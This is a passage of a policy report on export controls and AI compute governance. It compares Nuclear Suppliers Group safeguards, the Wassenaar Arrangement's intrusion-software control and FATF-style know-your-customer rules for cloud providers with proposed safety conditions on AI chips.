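The buyer must also have the Additional Protocol in force or, "pending this", be applying other suitable safeguards with the IAEA, including a regional system. That wording accommodated Argentina and Brazil. Under the guidelines, every country that meets the general criteria is eligible for enrichment technology, but suppliers may consider other factors and add their own conditions. Eligibility therefore doesn't guarantee a sale, just as a certificate under Trager and colleagues' scheme would not guarantee chips.

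### India and Pakistan

India had nuclear weapons and refused full-scope safeguards, so the 1992 rule cut it off from most nuclear trade. By the mid-2000s this had left India short of uranium, and its reactors were running well below capacity. In July 2005 the United States, which wanted India as a strategic partner, announced that it would seek to reopen nuclear trade.

The NSG agreed in September 2008. In return, India separated its civilian and military plants, accepted IAEA safeguards on the civilian ones and promised to sign an Additional Protocol. It also tightened its export controls and said it would continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. Members could then sell to the inspected plants. India had offered to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards and kept the rest, along with its weapons facilities, outside them.

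Supporters of the waiver could say it brought more reactors under inspection in a country that was never going to give up its weapons. Critics replied that the full-scope rule rewarded countries for doing without nuclear weapons, and that India had now received much of the reward while keeping them. Imported fuel for civilian reactors could also free India's own uranium for bombs. Both sides have a point, but the waiver was clearly written for one country, since Pakistan also had weapons and uninspected plants and received no such offer. The Arms Control Association adds that India's protocol is weak by the usual standard, and that no American company has sold India a reactor since the deal, although the Bush administration had argued that such sales would follow.

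Pakistan bought from China instead. When China joined the NSG in 2004, it was already committed to building a second reactor at Pakistan's Chashma site. It later supplied a third and a fourth, which it said an earlier agreement covered. It then supplied two larger reactors near Karachi and has since begun a fifth at Chashma. The IAEA inspects these reactors, but not Pakistan's whole programme. The exception for agreements that predate membership gives China some justification, though it is hard to see how it could cover reactors ordered a decade or more after China joined. The United States objected to the expansion at Chashma, but the NSG could not rule on the matter because it does not judge individual sales and could not reach a consensus without China.

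India applied for membership in 2016, and Pakistan applied within days. The NSG's list of factors for members to consider includes whether the applicant belongs to the NPT or an equivalent agreement. India's supporters treated this as one factor among several and pointed to India's record on exports, but China treated it as a requirement. Because the NSG decides by consensus, a single objection was enough to block India. Members also knew that India, once admitted, could block Pakistan indefinitely. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods, has the same consensus rule.

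### Two American agreements in the Gulf

Governments can ask for more than the NSG does. Before American companies can export reactors or fuel, the United States needs a 123 agreement with the buyer's government, named after the section of the Atomic Energy Act that lists nine conditions for such agreements. These include full-scope safeguards for countries without nuclear weapons and American consent to any enrichment of the material supplied.

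The United Arab Emirates accepted more than the law requires in its 2009 agreement. It gave up enrichment and reprocessing altogether (Al-Monitor, 2026), and the agreement included the Additional Protocol (American Nuclear Society, *Saudi Arabia, U.S. sign civil nuclear energy deal*). American officials came to call this combination the "gold standard". Of the 26 U.S. civil nuclear agreements now in force, only those with the UAE and Taiwan meet it, according to *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard* (Menton, 2026). The Additional Protocol alone is much more common, and Menton finds that Argentina and Brazil are the only American nuclear partners without it.

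Saudi Arabia resisted both demands for more than a decade, and the agreement it signed in July 2026 contains neither. The two governments will spend two years studying whether enrichment in the kingdom makes sense. If they then agree to proceed, a plant using American technology could enrich uranium to 5 percent, or to 20 percent after a further study. Enriching to 20 percent takes most of the work needed to reach the 90 percent typical of weapons. According to *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026), the United States has never supplied enrichment technology under a nuclear cooperation agreement.

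A bilateral safeguards agreement replaces the Additional Protocol. IAEA inspectors may visit only locations where the two countries cooperate, with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already on site. The Arms Control Association concludes that the agreement would not cover uranium mines run by Saudi Arabia alone, and that inspectors would probably have no right to visit undeclared sites. Undeclared sites were the weak point of safeguards in Iraq. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) nevertheless credits the two agreements with "the highest standards of nuclear safety and nonproliferation".

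It is also doubtful whether an enrichment plant would comply with the NSG's 2011 rule. Washington could argue that the bilateral agreement, which needs the IAEA board's approval, counts as suitable safeguards. But the rule allows such safeguards only "pending" an Additional Protocol, and Saudi Arabia has not agreed to adopt one.

The United States did obtain commercial terms. Saudi Arabia agreed to work on reactors and fuel with "qualified suppliers", a list that favours American companies. This is what the earlier model of bargaining would predict. Saudi Arabia had alternatives for reactors, having sought bids from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies. The American concession on enrichment is harder to explain, because that is where the United States faced the least competition. Menton and the Arms Control Association both observe that neither Russia nor China has shown much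 interest in selling Saudi Arabia enrichment technology.

The day after the signing, Davenport reports, President Trump wrote that the deal was "totally subject to" Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. The agreement itself contains no such condition. According to The Express Tribune's *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026), two senators expected a vote in early December on a measure to block the deal, but the measure was unlikely to pass. The agreement was expected to enter into force later that month, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026).

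An exception for one buyer may also weaken existing agreements with others. Menton notes that the UAE may seek to revise its own terms if the United States gives a neighbour easier ones. Such a clause makes strict conditions easier to accept, because the buyer knows its rivals won't get a better deal.

### Would an ally lose access, and would an outsider gain it?

On paper, the NSG treats allies and outsiders almost alike. Germany and Japan have to accept full-scope safeguards to buy a reactor, and so does a country with no powerful allies. In practice, countries outside a supplier's alliances do fairly well. Turkey, a NATO member, is buying reactors from Russia. According to the NSG's history, members have refused few NPT countries, and nearly all refusals involved countries with uninspected nuclear programmes. This is the group's account of itself, but it is consistent with how widely reactors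 have spread. A supplier may still refuse a country that meets every formal condition if it suspects that the sale would contribute to a weapons programme.

The record on the first question is worse. India and Pakistan both failed to meet the full-scope safeguards requirement, but each got reactors or fuel because a powerful supplier valued the relationship. The requirement held for countries that no major supplier was willing to exempt.

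The group's rules probably depend so little on buyers' loyalty because its members included rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union both attended the first meeting, and they could agree that buyers should accept inspectors but never on which side buyers should take. The United States and its partners don't need a rival government's approval for the conditions they put on chips, so they don't have to leave loyalty out to reach an agreement.

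### What inspectors can count

Nuclear safeguards rest on a quantity that everyone can define. For each plant and period, inspectors compare the material that should be there with the material they find:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 300 and ships 250. It should have 550 kilograms left. If inspectors measure 546, 4 kilograms are unaccounted for. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as a significant quantity, roughly the amount from which it can't rule out someone making a bomb.

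If a large plant handles 8,000 kilograms of material a year and can measure it only to within 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also use cameras and seals. They do, however, know what they are measuring and can estimate their error.

Developers and governments have no such unit for the safety of an AI model. Inspectors could count chips much as they count plutonium, which is itself the hazard, but the same chips can train a weather model or a model that helps design a pathogen.

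Thresholds are also less stable in AI. A limit on training compute goes out of date as training becomes more efficient, whereas the physics behind the 20 percent limit on enrichment doesn't change. Stolen model weights, unlike stolen plutonium, can be copied any number of times.

Another mismatch is that safeguards check whether a country is making weapons, not whether it runs its reactors safely. The Chernobyl reactor could have passed a safeguards inspection the day before it exploded. The NSG's 2011 criteria require a commitment to IAEA safety standards, but only from buyers of enrichment and reprocessing technology. The nuclear precedent therefore supports a rule against using chips for forbidden purposes more strongly than a rule requiring developers to be careful.

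The Additional Protocol is the more useful model for a safety condition because much of it concerns access and information. A country complies by opening a workshop or handing over a list of imports, and inspectors can confirm that it has done so without assessing how dangerous its programme is. A chip supplier could likewise require developers to admit outside testers and report incidents, and could check whether they had. It would still have to judge whether the tests were good enough to catch a dangerous AI model, and the IAEA's methods offer little help with that.

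## The Wassenaar Arrangement: common control lists without conditions on buyers

Allied governments have long coordinated controls on chips, and on most other civilian goods with military uses, through the Wassenaar Arrangement rather than the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The arrangement's 42 member countries, which include the United States, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, agree on lists of goods to control. They set almost no standards for how buyers behave, and since 2022 they have struggled to agree even on the lists, so the arrangement may be a poor place to agree on safety conditions.

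### From an embargo to a shared list

Wassenaar replaced CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, through which the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc from 1949. Members kept a common list of controlled goods, and a member needed the others' consent to make an exceptional sale to the bloc. A factory in communist Poland could not qualify to buy listed goods by guarding its machines well, because the controls applied to Poland as a member of the Soviet bloc.

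That basis disappeared with the Cold War. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015), CoCom's 17 members decided that its East-West focus no longer made sense and closed it on 31 March 1994. They kept using its lists while they negotiated a successor, and in September 1995 they brought Russia, Poland and three other former communist countries into the talks. The new body began work in 1996 with 33 members. China is not a member, and neither is Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

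Under its founding text, the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states". CSIS reads this as ruling out controls aimed at a single country. Each government decides alone whether to approve a sale, so members cannot block one another's exports as CoCom members could.

### What members do

Members agree by consensus on a list of weapons and a list of dual-use goods, which includes electronics and computers. A listed dual-use item should be important to building or improving military capabilities. Members also consider whether buyers can get it from non-members, whether governments can control its export effectively, and whether it can be specified clearly and objectively. A chip's processing performance is easy to specify that way, but how carefully a buyer tests its AI models is not. A civilian laboratory's carelessness may also have nothing to do with military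 capability.

Members then tell each other about certain sales and refusals. Suppose a company in Tarsia, an imaginary non-member country, orders a laser from a German firm. The laser is on the list of sensitive items, and Germany refuses a licence because it suspects a military use. Germany should notify the other members within 60 days, and its notice would normally name the buyer, the stated use and the reason for refusal. If the company then places the same order in France, the French government may approve it, and if it does so within three years of Germany's refusal, it only has to tell the other members. Wassenaar has no equivalent of the nuclear suppliers' "no undercut" policy. Its notices are also confidential, so other buyers can't learn from them what to do differently.

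The arrangement's best-practice guidelines are not binding, and each government chooses which to apply. They suggest that exporters obtain a written statement of how the buyer will use an item, a promise not to re-export it without permission, and proof of delivery. A list of questions for companies covers warning signs, such as a customer who offers to pay in cash or turns down the usual installation and training. These measures are meant to prevent diversion.

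A few guidelines do concern the buyer's wider conduct. One paper on arms build-ups covers whether a country might use its weapons to attack a neighbour or violate human rights. Guidelines on shoulder-fired missiles recommend that exporters consider whether the recipient can store them securely. But these guidelines are about weapons, and a government can still make the sale whatever it concludes.

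The arrangement expects more of countries that want to join, which should produce arms or industrial equipment, follow non-proliferation policies and maintain effective export controls. Members can be flexible about these criteria. They consider whether a country has joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, among other factors, but admitted India in 2017 although it has never joined. Membership gives a country a vote on the lists but no right to buy the goods on them.

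The Wassenaar Arrangement sets no common requirement that buyers of dual-use goods must meet to gain or keep access, whether they are allies or outsiders.

### The control on intrusion software

Badly written controls can also obstruct the people who make technology safer. In December 2013, members expanded the dual-use list to include tools for breaking into computers. European companies such as Gamma and Hacking Team had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents and journalists. Some European governments wanted the power to stop such sales.

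The members defined "intrusion software" as software designed to avoid detection by a device's monitoring tools or defeat its protections. It also had to extract or change data, or make a program run instructions from outside. The control covered products for creating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, but not the intrusion software itself, so a traveller with an infected phone did not need a licence. It also covered the technology for developing intrusion software. In export law, "technology" includes technical information, which someone can export by email.

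Security researchers objected that this described much of their own work. Suppose a researcher in Berlin finds a flaw in a router made in South Korea. To show that the flaw is serious, the researcher writes a program that gets past the router's protections and makes it run outside commands. The researcher then wants to send the manufacturer the program and explain how it works. The explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software, so the researcher might need a licence before sending it to the company that can fix the flaw. A criminal who finds the same flaw can use it at once. Because the controls exempt information in the public domain, the researcher could avoid the licence by publishing everything, but that would also help the criminal.

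The objections grew in May 2015, when BIS proposed an American version that would have required a licence for every destination except Canada. Companies also feared that they would need licences to discuss flaws with their own foreign employees. BIS received more than 250 comments, most of them critical, and did not adopt the proposal. That autumn, because of legal uncertainty about the control, HP withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo where researchers win prizes for demonstrating flaws.

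Dropping the control outright would have taken away some of the power governments had over spyware companies. In 2016, for example, Italy revoked Hacking Team's general permission to export, so the company had to seek approval for individual sales.

In December 2017 the members kept the control but exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response from its restrictions on technology. Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them. Cyber incident response means giving the people dealing with an attack the information they need. Members also narrowed the wording on products from everything that communicates with intrusion software to tools for its "command and control".

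The United States did not put its version into effect until March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision. It included a licence exception for many cybersecurity exports. The exception does not cover the most heavily sanctioned destinations, and it restricts sales to government customers in several other groups of countries (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024).

The original control went wrong because it defined dangerous tools and information by what they do. An attacker and a tester may write the same program for different recipients and purposes. Similarly, people who test whether an AI model would help someone make a biological weapon may have to write prompts that get past its safeguards and record the answers. If a chip supplier required developers to keep all such material from foreigners, a British tester might be unable to tell a Japanese developer about a dangerous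 failure.

A supplier could avoid this by exempting testing and incident reports from the start. A spyware company might then describe its sales as testing, but the 2017 exemptions limit this risk by requiring that the information go to people responsible for fixing the problem.

### Deadlock since 2022

Wassenaar members took four years to agree on the intrusion-software changes, even before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. CSIS estimates that adding a new item can take up to three years under favourable conditions. Since the invasion, Russia has blocked new controls on emerging technologies (Covington, *The EU's Strategic Use of Sanctions and Export Controls in 2026*, 2026).

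Members can still agree on less contentious changes. In December 2025 they updated entries on lasers, cameras, parachutes and paragliders, and removed some temperature sensors that no longer had military significance, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). Russia also appears to use the consensus rule to block new members. It has kept Montenegro out, according to The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control*.

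The United States and Russia both want to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but they have no comparable shared interest in advanced chips. Many other members now target Russia with export controls, so it has little reason to approve a longer list of goods that they could refuse to sell it.

At a meeting in January 2024, American and European officials discussed removing Russia from the Arrangement or working without it, according to WorldECR (2024), a trade publication on export controls. Expelling Russia would be difficult because members make every decision by consensus. Working without it was easier, and this approach became known as "Wassenaar minus one".

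### Matching national controls

Under this approach, governments put items that Russia has blocked on their own national lists. The United States then relaxes its requirements for countries whose controls match its own. In 2022, it had similarly exempted countries from some American licensing requirements if they committed to substantially similar controls on Russia and Belarus, according to the regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile.

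In September 2024 BIS applied the method to advanced technology. *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) imposed a worldwide licence requirement on items including quantum computers, some chipmaking equipment and industrial 3D printers, but not AI chips. It also created a licence exception, called Implemented Export Controls, for exports to countries with equivalent controls on the same items.

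BIS judges each item separately. By 2 December 2024, 14 foreign countries qualified for quantum computers but only five for the 3D printers, according to BIS's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024). Germany qualified for the computers but not the printers. South Korea, a treaty ally with a large chip industry, qualified for no items.

An ally that fails to match American controls therefore loses little. A German company can still apply for a licence to import the printer, and BIS presumes that it will approve, so the company probably loses only time. An outsider's chances of qualifying are harder to judge. BIS could add any country with equivalent controls, but it presented the rule as a way of working with "like-minded countries", and every foreign country that had qualified by December 2024 was an American ally or close partner.

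The exception resembles Trager and colleagues' proposal in making a country's access depend partly on its laws. BIS could in principle require equivalent rules on testing AI models instead of equivalent export controls, but those rules would be harder to compare. Officials can check whether two countries control quantum computers above the same technical threshold, whereas two laws that both require "adequate" testing may lead to very different tests. Officials would also learn little about enforcement from comparing laws.

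In Europe, some of this work has moved from national governments to the EU. France, Germany, the Netherlands and at least four other EU countries adopted national lists that could differ in wording and coverage, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. The European Commission has limited power to add controls that the international groups have not agreed, but its 2025 update included items that EU members endorsed and that lacked unanimous support in those groups. The new list appeared in November 2025, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*.

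The Commission's next update covers more AI hardware, adding some advanced computing chips and equipment for inspecting the masks used in extreme ultraviolet lithography, The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reported in September. The European Parliament and EU governments had two months to examine the update before publication. Britain planned similar changes for early December 2026, covering chipmaking equipment and advanced computing, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026).

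The United States and its partners have thus worked around Russia, but SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* finds no significant effort to dismantle the older groups. Wassenaar's members were due to meet again in December 2026 and mark the arrangement's thirtieth anniversary.

### Which allies could impose a safety condition

An ally that wanted to attach safety conditions to chip licences would first have to put the chips on a control list. Several allies have already listed goods without Wassenaar. EU law lets member states control unlisted goods on public security or human rights grounds, and the Netherlands used this power in 2023 to restrict chipmaking machines. Japan restricted 23 types of chipmaking equipment the same year under a 1949 law.

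Allies have much less power than the United States to single out a careless buyer. CSIS found that the EU and its members have no equivalent of the American Entity List and have to use sanctions to restrict particular companies. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan can restrict particular buyers, but their powers are narrower than American ones. Japan's list covers only organisations linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses, so Japanese officials would probably have no legal basis for blacklisting an AI developer that hid an accident.

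The EU has the most promising starting point. Its export rules cover cyber-surveillance technology that buyers could use for repression, according to the European Commission's *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence*, so European officials already have to consider how a buyer will use a civilian product. Governments could argue that a dangerous AI model threatens public security in a similar way, though a court might disagree. The Commission is evaluating the regulation and took comments until October 2026, but it did not present the evaluation as a review of AI safety.

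Even with the right law, an ally acting alone could control only some sales. In 2019 Japan tightened its controls on chipmaking chemicals sold to South Korea. Japanese companies responded by moving production to their South Korean subsidiaries, according to a World Bank analysis that CSIS cites. Japan had no foreign direct product rule to stop them. A European safety condition on chips could have the same gap if the seller can ship from outside Europe.

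Delays between announcing and enforcing controls are also an obstacle. Japan and the Netherlands already had the legal authority for their 2023 controls, but both announced them in March and began enforcing them months later. Chinese companies used the delay to stockpile chipmaking equipment, and China's imports of it rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023. A supplier that announced a safety condition well before enforcing it would give careless buyers a similar chance to stockpile.

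China has broader legal powers over exports than most American allies. Its 2020 export control law lets officials restrict unlisted goods when their use would endanger China's "national security or national interests". If Chinese companies begin exporting AI chips in large numbers, Beijing could impose conditions on how buyers use them without passing a new law.

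## Know-your-customer rules for cloud computing

Control lists cover goods and information that cross borders, but a customer who rents computing time may receive neither. American officials have borrowed the know-your-customer (KYC) duty from banking to control rented compute. A bank must identify its customers, keep records, report suspicious transactions to the authorities, and find out who ultimately owns the companies that open accounts. In the United States, these duties began with the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which required banks to keep records and report large cash transactions. After the September 11 attacks, Congress required banks to verify the identity of anyone opening an account.

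### The banking precedent

If only one country had strict rules, criminals could bank elsewhere. In 1989 the G7 countries therefore created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which writes common standards against money laundering and, since 2001, the financing of terrorism. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to its 40 recommendations.

Suppose banks in Tarsia, the imaginary country from earlier examples, open accounts for companies whose owners nobody knows. Officials from other governments review Tarsia's laws, visit the country, and rate both the rules and how well they work. If the results are poor enough, Tarsia usually gets a year to improve. After that, the FATF can put it on a public "grey list" and agree an action plan with its government. Tarsia leaves the list once a visiting team confirms that it has carried out the plan. The FATF puts the worst cases on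 a "black list" and asks governments to take measures against those countries. Iran and North Korea have been on the black list for many years.

The FATF cannot fine anyone or freeze an account. Most of the penalty comes from foreign banks, which may question payments from Tarsia, charge more for them or drop Tarsian customers. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, in a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, estimated that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by 7.6 percent of GDP on average. But Robert Kudrle, in a 2009 study of tax havens listed around 2000, found no consistent loss of banking business.

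There is better evidence that listing changes laws. The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that listed countries were more likely to criminalize terrorist financing as the FATF recommends, especially if they depended heavily on international markets. Pakistan was on the grey list from 2018 to 2022 and completed 34 required actions before coming off it. In February 2020, days before an FATF meeting, a Pakistani court convicted the militant leader Hafiz Saeed of terrorist financing.

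It is harder to tell whether listing changes what banks and other firms do. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested this for *Global Shell Games* (2014) by posing as consultants who wanted to set up anonymous companies. They emailed more than 3,700 firms that form companies for clients, in over 180 countries. In nearly half of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification. Firms in tax havens, which had been under pressure for years, followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries, and American firms were among the worst.

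The United States has never been on the FATF's grey list, although its 2016 review gave it the lowest rating for knowing who owns companies. In 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from a new duty to report their owners. The FATF's first list, begun in 2000, named 23 countries and territories, none of them FATF members at the time. Politics has also affected who stays listed. India's foreign minister said in 2021 that Indian efforts had kept Pakistan on the grey list.

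Even so, the FATF does better on the two questions than the nuclear suppliers did. Iceland and Turkey, both NATO members, have been on the grey list, and Pakistan got off it by changing its laws and prosecuting people. So an ally can lose some access and an outsider can regain it, though the most powerful member seems safe. A similar body for compute could review how well each country supervises its cloud providers, much as Trager and colleagues propose that inspectors review national AI regulators.

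### From bank accounts to cloud accounts

The American cloud rules began as a measure against hackers. A foreign hacker can rent an American server, attack a hospital from it and move to another before investigators obtain the customer's records. On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities. The department had 180 days, according to SC Media's *Last-minute Trump order adds new security regulation to cloud providers*. It asked for comments in September 2021 but did not propose a rule until January 2024.

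By then KYC had acquired a second purpose, overseeing the development of frontier AI. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, published by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim in October 2023, proposed that providers identify customers who rent enough compute to develop frontier models, keep records on them, and report high-risk cases to the government. Officials would adjust the threshold as technology changed, so that ordinary customers stayed outside the scheme. Egan and Heim argued that the scheme would give the government early warning of sudden advances in AI and allow more precise controls than a ban on chip sales, since providers can limit or suspend individual accounts.

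The same month, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to require reports when foreign customers train large models on American cloud services. It also extended identity checks to foreign resellers, which rent capacity from American providers and resell it.

### What the 2024 proposal required

Commerce combined the two orders in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). If a Tarsian developer wanted to rent chips from an American provider, the provider would first ask for the developer's name, address, email address, telephone number and payment details, and would record the IP addresses it used to access the account. The provider would also need the same details for the developer's beneficial owners, meaning anyone who owned at least 25 percent of the company or substantially controlled it.

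The provider would then verify these identities until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. Each provider could design its own procedure, but it would have to decide in advance when to refuse, restrict or close the account of a customer it could not verify. It would keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. Every year it would certify to Commerce that its procedures were up to date and report any foreign customers it had failed to verify. A customer with only American owners would answer the initial questions but would not need to be verified.

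If the Tarsian developer rented through a reseller in Singapore, the reseller would have to make the same checks. The American provider would be responsible for seeing that it did, and would have to give Commerce a copy of the reseller's procedures within ten days of a request. The provider would have to end the relationship within 30 days of learning that the reseller had not fixed a known failure. But the proposal did not treat a provider's foreign subsidiaries as American providers, so some customers could probably have avoided the checks by signing up with a subsidiary.

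If the developer then trained a large model, the provider would have to report it within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it. "Knowledge" would include awareness that such training was highly probable, so a provider could not excuse itself by deliberately ignoring the signs. The duty would also cover less obvious arrangements, such as an American company investing in a foreign developer partly by giving it cloud credits.

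The report would identify the customer and give the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, and the type of chip. It would also describe how the developer protected its model weights and list any unauthorised access to them in the previous four years. It would not have to cover whether anyone had evaluated the model. Commerce could ask follow-up questions about national security risks, but the developer would not need its approval before training.

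Commerce left the exact size threshold to later rules. Executive Order 14110 had set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations, 100 times the level at which Trager and colleagues would require a training licence.

A provider could get an exemption from most of the identity rules by running a good programme against abuse, though it would still have to report large training runs. The provider would need to list warning signs, such as suspicious identity documents or unusual account activity, watch for them, and respond, for example by suspending the account. Senior managers would have to oversee the programme. The Commerce Secretary would consult the defence, justice, homeland security and intelligence chiefs before granting an exemption, and could revoke it at any time. Cooperating with police investigations and sharing data with other providers would count in an applicant's favour.

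This exemption rewarded cloud providers for good practices concerning hacking, but a developer that tested its models carefully would have gained nothing from it.

The proposal also included a form of blacklist. Commerce could restrict or ban accounts for customers in a country where a significant number of people used American cloud services for cyberattacks, or for particular foreigners with a record of doing so. Alliances were not among the criteria, but officials would consider the effect on foreign policy and whether the country had a treaty with the United States on sharing evidence. Both factors would tend to favour allies. A restriction would expire after a year unless Commerce renewed it.

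### A proposal without a final rule

The AGORA database of AI laws still listed the rule as unfinished in a version of its entry, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a March 2025 copy. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo by Tang and Tran (2026) for the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that cloud services still had no dedicated system of controls in February 2026.

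In January 2025, President Trump revoked one of the two orders behind the proposal, Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which removed the instruction to collect reports on training runs. The other order, from 2021, appears to remain in force. A presidential notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists it among the measures taken against foreign cyberattacks and names only the 2023 order as revoked. Commerce could therefore probably still require identity checks, but no executive order now requires it to ask about AI training.

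### Is renting compute an export?

The 2021 order relies on emergency powers rather than export law, specifically the emergency over foreign hacking that President Obama declared in 2015, which presidents have to renew every year. A rule under that emergency needs some connection to cyberattacks, which is why the 2024 proposal defined the models it covered by their potential use in hacking. A requirement to test whether models could help with biological weapons would be harder to justify under the same emergency.

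Export law would be a more natural basis for conditions on AI chips, but it does not clearly cover renting them remotely. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government regulate the export, re-export and transfer within a foreign country of items, which may be physical products, software or technical information. A Tarsian developer that rents chips in Virginia may take away only a model it made itself. BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity is not in itself an export, although sending a customer controlled software or technical information can be. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Senator McCormick's office, also notes that the 2018 act does not explicitly address remote access.

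If the chips are abroad, the government can attach conditions to their export, as BIS did in its November 2026 rule on data centres in third countries. Experts whom Tang and Tran consulted called this "quite doable" and suggested requiring screened users, approved locations and records that auditors can check. They thought data centres in the United States posed a harder problem, since the chips there may never have been exported.

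A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *Remote Access Security Act*, would fill the gap by making remote access a fourth activity that export law can regulate. It would cover a foreign person's use of a controlled item remotely over a network, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed of planned rules but would not need their approval.

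The bill would not ban any customer or require any checks. Tang and Tran expect that enforcing it would require more know-your-customer checks, since a provider can't refuse a barred customer without knowing who its customers are. The bill's definition of a "foreign person" doesn't single out China, because it can include someone from an allied country. Commerce could perhaps use the new power to license large rentals on condition that the customer evaluates its models, if it could show that untested models pose a serious security risk, but the bill doesn't require it to do so.

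The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate received it the next day and sent it to the Banking Committee, which already had a companion bill, the *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from two Republicans and two Democrats. By June 2026 Congress had taken no further action on the House bill, according to Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*. If neither version becomes law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

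In June 2026, two House members proposed the Cloud Security Act, which would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). One of them, Josh Gottheimer, said it would give companies the legal clarity to do so. The bill is more modest than the 2024 proposal, which would have required providers to report large foreign training runs whether or not they suspected anything.

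### Cost, privacy and lost customers

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, asked the government to revise or rescind the 2021 order. It argued that KYC was costly, especially for small companies, and did little to reduce abuse of cloud services on a large scale. It preferred incentives for good cybersecurity. Other commenters had warned the Commerce Department that skilled hackers would get around identity checks.

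Commerce put the total cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide partly because officials did not know how many companies resell cloud services. The low figure assumes 25 affected companies and the high figure assumes 1,837. The higher count includes every telecommunications reseller in the country, most of which probably do not sell cloud computing. Commerce expected the checks to take an employee about 20 minutes per customer on average. Small resellers could adopt their supplier's procedures, but Commerce refused to exempt them from the rules because attackers could then use them to gain access.

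The Chamber's objection is more convincing when applied to hackers than to AI developers. A hacker may need one cheap server for a week and can pay for it with a stolen card. A company training a frontier model needs thousands of chips for months and will probably negotiate a contract worth millions of dollars. Checking its identity adds almost nothing to the cost of the deal, and a false identity is harder to keep up for that long. A company could still hide its identity, however, and Tang and Tran cite reports that Chinese-linked customers have reached cloud services through intermediaries.

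A developer could also avoid the reporting threshold by splitting a training run among several providers. If the threshold is 10²⁶ operations and a developer divides a run of that size equally among ten providers, each sees only 10²⁵. Some of the experts Tang and Tran consulted thought the threshold might have to be about ten times lower to catch this. Providers might also have to compare payment details and patterns of use across accounts, so more researchers and ordinary companies would come under scrutiny. Other experts replied that a carefully chosen threshold would still exempt nearly everyone, because typical research uses far less compute than frontier training.

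Foreign customers have another privacy concern, since one stated purpose of the 2024 proposal was to make it easier for American police to get their records. Commerce replied that it had tried to make the proposal consistent with European and other privacy law. The department dropped the idea of collecting national identity numbers and would have limited which of a provider's employees could see the records. Those safeguards address careless handling of the data, but they would not reassure a Tarsian company that does not want the American government to know what it is training.

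Commenters warned that the power to ban accounts would push foreign customers towards providers based in other countries, and Commerce promised to weigh the competitive harm before using that power. The department's cost estimate covers paperwork and staff time but not lost sales. Tang and Tran say that stricter checks can also give a government more reason to build its own computing capacity, partly because it fears espionage.

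Companies that rent a few dozen chips could leave the big American providers more easily than frontier developers, which have few alternatives. Applying the rules only above a high threshold of computing use therefore protects American sales as well as privacy. If the main provider countries agreed to require the same questions, customers would also gain less by switching. Banks had the same problem before the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) set common standards, but no comparable body exists for cloud computing.

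### Who and how much, but not how safely

A provider that follows KYC rules knows who its customer is, at least on paper. It also knows how much compute the customer has rented, because it meters usage for billing, and this sets a limit on the size of any training run. Suppose the Tarsian developer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days, and each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations

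The provider can tell from its own records that any run on those chips stayed below 10²⁶ operations, but finding out what the chips were doing is harder.

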